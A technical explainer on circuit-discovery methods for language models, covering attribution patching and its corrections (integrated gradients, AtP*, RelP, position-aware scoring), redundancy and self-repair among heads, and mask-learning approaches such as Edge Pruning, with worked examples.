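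## Where the gradient estimate goes wrong and how it is corrected

### Flat regions

Attribution patching treats the metric as a straight-line function of each activation. The estimate is wrong wherever the true function bends between the clean and the corrupted value, as it does for one of the two components in the earlier example:

m = 3·max(0, a − 1) + 2b

On the corrupted prompt, a = 0 and b = 0.5, and on the clean prompt, a = 2 and b = 1.5. The estimate for b was exact. Patching a from 0 to 2 while b stays at 0.5 raises m from 1 to 4, so the indirect effect of a is 3, out of a total difference of 5 between the two prompts. But m doesn't change with a when a is below 1, so the gradient at a = 0 is 0, and so is the attribution score.

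Noising starts from the clean run, where the gradient is 3, so the estimate is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6. The metric falls by only 3, from 6 to 3, so the estimate is double the true effect. In the other direction, the estimate for the same component is 0.

Many networks apply the function max(0, z), called a ReLU, to their MLP neurons. GPT-2 uses GELU, a similar but smooth function that is also nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. Kramár and colleagues remove some of the error by scoring each neuron by its value after the activation function instead of before it. Real patching gives the same result either way, but the gradient estimate no longer has to approximate the activation function. In the example, max(0, a − 1) goes from 0 to 1 and the gradient with respect to it is 3 everywhere, so its score is exactly 3. Nonlinearities in later layers can still cause error.

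### Averaging the gradient along a path

Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values. Splitting the interval from a = 0 to a = 2 into four equal parts gives the midpoints 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients there are 0, 0, 3 and 3, which average 1.5. Multiplying this average by the change in a gives 1.5 × 2 = 3, the true effect.

This is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method for scoring pixels or words that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They wanted attribution methods to satisfy a condition they called sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the network's outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate it whenever the output has flattened out at the input. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, such as a black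 image, the integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

The exact average is an integral, which Sundararajan and colleagues approximate with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) over all features, a property called completeness. If a and b in the example move together from their corrupted to their clean values, their integrated gradients are 3 and 2, which sum to 5, the difference between m = 6 and m = 1. Plain gradients give a total of 2 at the corrupted end and 8 at the clean end.

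Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) as its inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the line. Another method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs one by one, gives each input ½. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Under denoising, both indirect effects are 0, because the function behaves like an AND gate and changing either input alone leaves the minimum at 0. Even a perfectly computed integrated gradient can therefore differ from the effect of patching one part.

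The straight line is also a choice, since every path from baseline to input gives scores that sum correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but that different sets of axioms do uniquely identify the method.

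### Interpolating inputs or activations

For circuits, the corrupted prompt serves as the baseline. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues developed, moves the input along the path and lets every activation follow. With five steps it works like this:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Mix the two prompts' token embeddings in five proportions, from 20% clean and 80% corrupted up to 100% clean.
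3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each mixture, and store the gradient of the metric at every node's input.
4. For each edge from u to v, average the five gradients at the input of v. Take the dot product with the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs.

The last step is the same as in EAP, except that it uses an average gradient instead of a single one. The procedure takes about five times as long as EAP, but still far less time than patching every edge. It also works with the KL divergence, since the gradient is no longer zero once the input differs from the clean prompt.

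Five steps is few for integrated gradients. In the example, if *a* moved in proportion to the embeddings, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 would give a score of 3.6 instead of 3. Hanna and colleagues found that even three steps gave faithful circuits on the three tasks where they varied the number of steps. They suggest this is because clean and corrupted prompts are probably much closer together than a photograph and a black image, and because finding a good circuit may not require accurate scores.

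Their measurements support the second reason. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores always correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8, and more strongly than EAP's did. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the true ranking than EAP's did. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

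A circuit's faithfulness can depend on a single edge. For subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP underrated the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits had zero faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score and avoided the failure. On IOI with the logit difference as the metric, however, circuits from either method levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

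*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) interpolates activations instead. It leaves the prompt unchanged, sets a component's activation to ten values between the two recorded ones, and averages the gradients. If only one activation changes, the average gradient times the change in activation approaches the exact indirect effect as the number of steps grows. The method also avoids unnatural mixtures of word embeddings.

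The drawback is that this version needs many more runs. Components that don't feed into one another can share a run, but setting an early component changes the later ones, so each stage of the model needs its own set of runs. GPT-2 small has 25 such stages, counting the embedding, 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs. Ten steps for each would take 250 forward and backward passes, compared with five for EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues adapted this version to edges and found its circuits about as faithful as those from their own method, EAP-IG.

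They also tried a version that needs less computation, averaging only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. It did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. In the worked example it gives the correct 3, but only because the bend lies halfway between 0 and 2. If the bend were at 1.5, the true effect would be 1.5, but the two-point average would still give 3.

### Saturated attention

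An attention head compares a query with each key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. When one position already gets nearly all the weight, small changes in its score barely change the weights, so the gradient for its key is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues call this saturation and identify it as a major source of false negatives.

When only one key in a head changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score's lead over the other positions combined. If s is 8 on the clean prompt and patching the key lowers it to −8, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003, so the head almost stops attending to that position. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.0003, so the gradient estimate of the fall is about 0.005. Averaging the slopes at the two endpoints doesn't help, because the curve is equally flat at s =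 −8. The five steps of EAP-IG would give an estimate of 0.95 if s moved evenly from 8 to −8.

In AtP\*, their corrected version of attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues compute the softmax step exactly and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. For each query or key, they compute the attention weights that the patch would produce, then multiply the change in these weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights. For queries, this means combining the corrupted run's queries with the clean run's keys. Each key affects the attention weights at every later position, so recomputing the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. A more efficient procedure reduces this to the square. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

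They tested the correction on the open model Pythia-12B, using a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and a corrupted version about Beijing. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these nodes changed the attention weights a great deal, as the explanation predicts. Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention nodes in this test.

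### Cancelling effects

A component can raise the metric by one route and lower it by another. Suppose a head's direct effect on the logits is +1.00 and its effect through a later layer is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, that effect comes out at −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* counters this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for every layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. The final score is

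(1 / (L − 1)) × the sum over all L layers of |the estimate with that layer's gradient at zero|

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the negative route runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, 1.00. Blocking the head's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The sum is 1.10 and the score is 0.10. The score matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the head no longer disappears from the ranking. Because the method takes absolute values, the score doesn't show whether the component helps or hurts.

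In the Barcelona test, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst-placed neurons. Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation had caused the original poor ranks by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means other routes cancel most of the direct effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation, but the third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes.

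GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the extra computation. It is most useful for a single pair of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, and a component missed on one pair will often show up in an average over many.

### Checking for missed components

Both corrections can still miss important nodes, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. They patch random groups of nodes, one group per run, and record the effects. For each node outside the top of the ranking, they compare the average effect of groups that contain it with the average effect of groups that don't. A t-test on the difference then gives an upper limit on the effects of the lower-ranked nodes. For instance, it can show with 99% confidence that no node outside the top 1,024 has an effect above a certain size.

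The check assumes that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects. It needs many runs for a single prompt pair, but it takes relatively little compute for a large set of prompts, because each random group can use a different pair.

The experiments covered Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP and AtP\* did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. But measuring the true effects takes so much compute that Kramár and colleagues could test only a few prompt sets, many of them single pairs. They also scored only small nodes, such as individual neurons and queries at one position, and no edges.

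### Layer normalisation and large changes

Nanda found that the linear estimate was decent for small activations, such as a head's output, but bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. Layer normalisation is a plausible explanation. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the vector at a roughly constant length.

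To see the difficulty in two dimensions, ignore the mean and suppose that normalisation scales every vector to length 1. Let the residual stream be (1, 0) on the corrupted prompt and (0, 1) on the clean one. At (1, 0), a small change in the first number only changes the vector's length, which normalisation undoes, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The linear estimate of the patched vector is therefore (1, 1), but the true vector is (0, 1). The estimate adds the clean information without removing the corrupted information. A single head usually turns the residual stream by a much smaller angle, and the error is then close to zero.

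Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this explanation by removing normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. Removing normalisation also eliminated the error in another linear method, which estimates a head's direct effect on the logits while holding the normalisation scale fixed. In GPT-2 small, that error had averaged 49% of the true effect.

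Correcting for normalisation did not significantly improve attribution patching on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. "Attribution Patching" reports this result as unexpected and suggests that the error comes from non-linearities elsewhere in the network, which leaves attention and the MLPs as possible sources. Normalisation may still matter in other cases, since this was one task in one small model, but it is evidently not always the main cause of error.

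Large errors also occur at the start of the model. Marks and colleagues found that plain gradients estimated most effects well in Pythia-70M but underestimated those of the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients significantly reduced these errors. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) reports the same weakness at GPT-2 small's first MLP and repeats Nanda's explanation that this MLP works as an extension of the embedding. Swapping one word for another therefore changes much of the MLP's output at once, and a linear estimate is least reliable for large changes.

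### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a vector from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining predictions. LRP starts with the output and passes it backwards as "relevance", using fixed rules to divide each component's share among its inputs. The rules are meant to keep the total relevance the same in every layer.

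Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list these rules for transformers:

| Part of the model | Rule | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | LN-rule | Treat the number the vector is divided by as a constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation | Identity-rule | Write the function as its input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant |
| Linear layer | 0-rule | Use the ordinary gradient (variants reduce noise or favour positive contributions) |
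| Attention | AH-rule | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Multiplicative gate | Half-rule | Pass back half of the ordinary gradient |

The Half-rule prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 2 by 3, each factor times its gradient is 6, so the two attributions sum to 12 even though the output is 6. Halving each attribution makes the sum equal the output.

The Identity-rule can help in flat regions of GELU, which is defined as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) rises from 0 to 1. At z = −0.75, the curve reaches its minimum and its gradient is almost exactly 0, but the rule replaces the gradient with Φ(−0.75), which is 0.23. If a patch raises z to 1, the neuron's output rises by 1.01. The gradient estimate is about 0.001, while the rule's estimate is 0.40, which is still too low but no longer negligible. For a ReLU, the rule gives the same value as the gradient, so RelP would make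 the same mistakes as attribution patching on the worked example.

The rules change only how the backward pass treats certain operations, so RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods against real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives each method's correlation with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect linear match and AtP is plain attribution patching.

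| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
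| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP's most striking improvement was on MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Attribution patching's near-zero score could come from a few bad errors on important components, such as the first MLP, because this kind of correlation gives great weight to extreme values. The score therefore doesn't show that attribution patching misjudged every MLP. RelP did slightly worse than attribution patching on attention outputs in GPT-2 small. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP did better in all three comparisons, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62.

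Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied several rules together, so the correlations don't show which rule helped most. The experiment by Baroni and colleagues suggests that the gain may come more from the activation-function rule than from the normalisation rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the attention rule out of their experiments. Relevance therefore passed through the softmax as an ordinary gradient, so the saturation problem remains. The attention rule wouldn't solve it either, because it holds the attention weights constant, which would give all queries and keys a score of zero.

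LRP also faces an objection in principle, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017. LRP can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. This is a problem even for circuit research, which studies how a network computes its function, because a component's indirect effect depends only on what the rest of the model does with its output, not on how the rest is written. A score that changes when someone rewrites the later layers in an equivalent form can't always equal that effect. Users must also choose suitable LRP rules for each new architecture, which they don't have to do with gradients.

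### Separate scores for token positions

Even accurate scores can mislead when researchers add them across token positions. EAP usually gives each edge one score for the whole prompt, although the same head may do different things at different positions. If an edge contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another, its total is 0. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

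*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) measured both problems with summing edge scores over positions, using IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores of opposite sign from canceling across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while lists made in the same way from different samples of prompts differed in 3.9% of their edges. Ranking edges by their strongest position instead of their total changed 17.5% of the list.

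Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections by which attention moves information between positions, which ordinary EAP leaves implicit. To score the link from a key at position 3 to a head's output at position 8, they proceed as follows:

1. Take the head's queries, keys and values from the clean run, and replace the key at position 3 with its corrupted value.
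2. Recompute the softmax and the head's output at position 8.
3. Subtract the original output, and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient of the metric at the head's output.

They treat values and queries the same way. PEAP also avoids the saturation error that Kramár and colleagues found in queries and keys, because step 2 uses the real softmax.

On the Greater-Than task, PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary EAP circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges, counting an edge once for each position. On IOI, positional circuits were also much smaller at high faithfulness in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B.

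This requires more scores, because each head has links between every pair of positions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 such pairs, counting each position's link to itself, and every pair needs one score for the key and another for the value. Averaging over prompts is also harder, because the fifth word of one sentence may play the same role as the seventh word of another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans such as "subject" or "start year". They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply the schemas. Circuits found with these schemas were about as faithful as those found with human-designed ones, provided that Claude was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the prediction.

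A schema works only if every prompt has the same spans in the same order. The method sums signed scores within each span and takes a signed average over the dataset, so positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span or between prompts.

### Disagreement between the corrected estimates

EAP-IG and RelP would agree with each other if both came close to the true patching effects. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran both methods on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions. The two methods' scores for heads and MLPs on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

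EAP-IG and RelP accordingly produced different circuits. For each task, Li and Subramani built circuits from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They measured overlap as the number of components in both methods' circuits divided by the number in either, which was 0.23, or 0.16 with single neurons as nodes. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped far more, at 0.56, so the choice of estimator changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG tended to favour MLPs, which made up more than 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models, and it drew more components from early layers than RelP did.

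The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and both may be. Real patching could check the heads and MLPs, because these models have only 234 to 1,188 of them and each takes one forward pass per prompt. With neurons as nodes, the count is 229,376 to 350,208, so the same check would take roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many forward passes.

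## From scores for single parts to a whole circuit

### Selecting edges from a ranking

After scoring every edge, a circuit-finding method must still select which edges to keep. The simplest rules are a threshold, which keeps every edge above a fixed score, and top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring edges. Both rules select edges without regard to how they fit together, and Haklay and colleagues note that the resulting circuit often lacks a proper connection between the embeddings and the logits.

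Including an edge in a circuit has no effect unless the edge lies on a path from the input to the logits within the circuit. If a node has no path to the logits, nothing that reaches it can affect the output. If a node has no incoming edges in the circuit, all its inputs are corrupted, so its output is too, and its outgoing edges carry the same values as if they had been ablated.

Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output:

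1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, along with its sending node if that is new.
4. Repeat until the circuit has the desired number of edges.

Every node added this way has a path to the logits, but some may have no path from the embeddings. Haklay and colleagues delete those nodes at the end.

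This procedure is greedy and can select a poor circuit. Suppose an edge from head A to head B scores 5, and B passes its signal on through 50 edges that score 0.1 each. The procedure can't add the strong edge until it has added one of the weak ones, which carries only a fiftieth of the effect. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best-connected subgraph exactly is NP-hard. Newer alternatives to the greedy procedure include integer programming, bootstrapped scores and ensembles of several methods.

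Researchers must also choose whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score. Signed ranking leaves out edges that work against the right answer, which makes the circuit better at the task. Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores because components such as the Negative Name Mover Heads are a significant part of what the model does. The choice depends on whether the circuit should perform well or behave like the model. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a paper on edge selection, reports that absolute ranking can admit too many negative edges and so make the circuit less faithful. The signs can also be unreliable. For IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges scored positive on some of ten samples and negative on others.

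### Redundant parts and parts needed together

All these rules assume that an edge's individual score shows how much it matters to the circuit. Two small cases show how this assumption can fail even when every score is exact. Each has two heads, with outputs h₁ and h₂ that are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The heads are redundant in the first case, while the model needs both in the second.

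| Intervention | Redundant: m = min(1, h₁ + h₂) | Needed together: m = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one head in the clean run | m stays at 1 | m falls to 0 |
| Corrupt both heads in the clean run | m falls to 0 | m falls to 0 |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | m rises to 1 | m stays at 0 |
| Restore both heads in the corrupted run | m rises to 1 | m rises to 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda used OR and AND gates to compare the two directions of patching. In an OR gate, the two heads are redundant, and top-k selection with noising scores discards both, so the circuit loses the behaviour. In an AND gate, the model needs both heads together, and top-k selection with denoising scores discards both.

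The gradient approximation does not cause this problem, because its estimate for each single head is exact. At the clean values, h₁ + h₂ = 2, where min(1, h₁ + h₂) is flat, so the estimated effect of corrupting one redundant head is 0, which is also the true effect.

Integrated gradients give a different result if both heads move together between their corrupted and clean values. In either case, the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so each head gets a score of ½. This score misestimates the effect of patching one head, but it is nonzero for both heads. This may partly explain why EAP-IG can find more faithful circuits than EAP even though its errors are not consistently smaller.

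Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, express the problem as an interaction between two edges:

interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching the first − effect of patching the second

With noising, the interaction between the two heads is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1 if they are redundant and −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 if both are needed together. Tan and colleagues also show that if two edges enter the same input and patching changes their signals by the small vectors d₁ and d₂, the interaction is approximately d₁ᵀQd₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input. EAP is a linear estimate that uses only first derivatives, so it omits this term. EAP-IG captures some of the curvature but spreads it over the scores of single edges, which can't show which edges interact.

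Real patching has the same difficulty. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's indirect effect includes interactions with other components as well as the effect that passes through the component itself. In the IOI circuit, components whose importance depends on others can look irrelevant or more important than they are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also find that attempts to fix this by changing the estimator or the unit of analysis fail in predictable ways.

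Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately and both directions of patching find all the inputs. They also explain why ACDC and EAP handle OR gates differently. ACDC removes the first redundant edge because removing it changes nothing, but this makes the second edge indispensable, so ACDC keeps it. EAP scores each edge with the other still in place, so it keeps neither.

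Their remedy is to run a circuit finder in both directions and combine the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size, because otherwise some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group.

Chen and colleagues tested the combination in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuits contained more of the backup routes. The difference in damage was largest for EAP. In ACDC's circuits for IOI, almost all the edges into an OR gate came from components with the same function, while the edges into an AND gate typically came from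 components with different functions. However, a faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, and the combined circuits were no more faithful than the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes the practical advantage of the combined circuits hard to demonstrate.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The Backup Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues found are a real case of redundancy. They are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the loss when researchers ablate an earlier one.

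In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair by comparing the change in a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in the logit itself. If the contribution falls by 1.0 but the logit falls by only 0.4, other components have made up 0.6. They ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data, and also tested models of other sizes and families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, and ablation still caused a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

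Some self-repair comes from reduced suppression rather than from backup heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect of ablating the Name Mover Heads in layer 9 on IOI. Normally, the output of these heads leads the Negative Name Mover Heads to attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Without that output, the negative heads attend to the name less and suppress it less. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead attend to the name more and copy it.

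Any score computed in the intact model can miss a component that becomes active only after such a loss. Suppose the metric is the sum of three outputs, m = p + b + n. The primary head outputs p = 1, the backup outputs b = max(0, 1 − p), and the third head always outputs n = 0. In the intact model, b and n are both 0, m has a gradient of 1 with respect to each, and ablating either changes nothing. Setting p to 0 raises b to 1, so m stays at 1. Ablating the backup as well then lowers m to 0.

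Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that cases like this exist and propose a score for finding them. The researcher first names a primary set of components. The score for every other component is then

size of its ablation effect with the primary set removed − size of its ablation effect in the intact model

The method needs two ablation runs per component, plus two runs that all components share. Subtracting the second term prevents components that were already important from dominating the ranking.

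Gong and colleagues tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the three Name Mover Heads as the primary set. Removing them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The task was to identify those eight among the 141 remaining heads.

| Score | AUC for finding the backup heads |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
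| Real ablation of one head, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Growth in the ablation effect after removing the Name Mover Heads | 0.941 |

Real ablation did no better than the gradient estimates, so the failure comes from testing heads one at a time, not from the linear approximation. Gradient estimates did work when Gong and colleagues computed AtP\* scores with and without the Name Mover Heads and took the difference, which gave an AUC of 0.938.

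They also checked that the selected heads do the repair. After removing the Name Mover Heads, they held the top eight heads at their original outputs so they couldn't compensate, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups (AUC 0.40), so a researcher has to know which primary heads to remove before the method can find their backups. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 between the scores and the repair each head carried out over twelve further tests.

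Redundancy can also involve large groups. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradient scores with ablation results in transformers trained on two algorithmic tasks, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 for reversing a sequence but only 0.27 for sorting one. Some early-layer components had high gradient scores even though ablating them one at a time did little harm. Ablating them together did 14 times as much damage as the individual results predicted. Ye treats the high gradient scores as errors, but the joint result suggests that single ablation also understated these components' importance as a group.

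### Learning a mask for all edges at once

Mask learning avoids ranking edges by their separate effects. It gives every edge a mask, a number that is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, and searches for the set of masks that works best as a whole. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the goal as

minimise the average divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, provided that at least a share c of the edges is removed

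Because the masks can only be 0 or 1, this is again a search through 2ⁿ subgraphs. Edge Pruning, their method, lets the masks take any value in between, so that gradient descent can adjust them while the model's weights stay fixed. The input to a node v becomes

input of v = the sum over all senders u of [z × (current output of u) + (1 − z) × (output of u on x′)]

where z is the mask of the edge from u to v. A mask of 0.7 passes on a mixture that is 70% current output and 30% corrupted output.

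The chain rule gives the slope of the loss L for each mask:

∂L/∂z = (current output of u − output of u on x′) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Apart from the sign, this is the EAP formula, and the slopes equal the EAP scores when all masks are 1 and the logit difference replaces L. EAP computes the slopes once, whereas mask learning repeatedly changes all the masks slightly, runs the model again and computes new slopes. Each edge's slope therefore comes to reflect which other edges have already been partly masked out.

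For the redundant heads, with masks z₁ and z₂ on their edges, the metric is min(1, z₁ + z₂). Pressure to remove edges can lower both masks without reducing the metric until they sum to 1. After that, lowering either one reduces the metric, so the objective favours keeping one head but not the second, whereas EAP with noising discards both. Chen and colleagues found that Edge Pruning generally recovers one edge of an OR gate, and that which one depends on the masks' starting values, so different runs can return different circuits for the same behaviour.

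Edge Pruning needs a few further devices to work:

- **Masks that reach 0 and 1.** During training, each mask is a random number with an adjustable distribution. The method stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips it back to between 0 and 1. Many masks then land exactly on 0 or 1, but the distribution can still be trained by gradient descent. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 settles the remaining cases.
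- **A rising sparsity target.** A penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target that increases during training.
- **Masks for nodes.** Edge masks alone had difficulty removing enough edges. A second set of masks can switch off a node's entire output, which removes many edges at once.
- **Separate storage of outputs.** Every node receives its own mixture, so the nodes can't all read from one residual stream. The model has to keep each earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

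Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. All circuits in the table below leave out about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of about 0.69.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
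| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning's time hardly grows with dataset size because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. On small datasets, EAP is far faster. The methods' results were also closer on IOI with a single template and on a pronoun task with two likely answers, where Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that simple approximations are good enough. They didn't test EAP-IG, so the large gap in the table is between Edge Pruning and EAP's plain gradient estimate.

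They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, on logical expressions such as "not False and True". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about one prompt in ten. Even a circuit of a thousand edges is hard to interpret, and finding these circuits took 32 H100 GPUs.

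Mask learning can also aim for completeness directly. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, train masks for individual weights as well as edges, using a loss with three terms. The first rewards the circuit for giving the same answers as the full model, and the second rewards small circuits. The third rewards the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, for spreading its probability evenly over the possible answers. When two heads are redundant, leaving one outside the circuit would let the rest of the model still do the task, so this term favours including both.

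Yu and colleagues report that earlier circuits found by patching perform close to chance when run alone, while the model with those circuits removed still does the task adequately. This criticism depends partly on their use of zero ablation, which sets the removed parts to zero. They consider it the strictest test, but the patching studies had rejected it because it can put the model in unnatural states.

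Researchers are still changing the objective. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) combines the KL divergence with a term that penalises the circuit unless the correct answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's by a set margin.

### Using attribution to shorten the search

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning, and Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They score all the edges with EAP, remove those below a deliberately low threshold, and search the rest with Edge Pruning.

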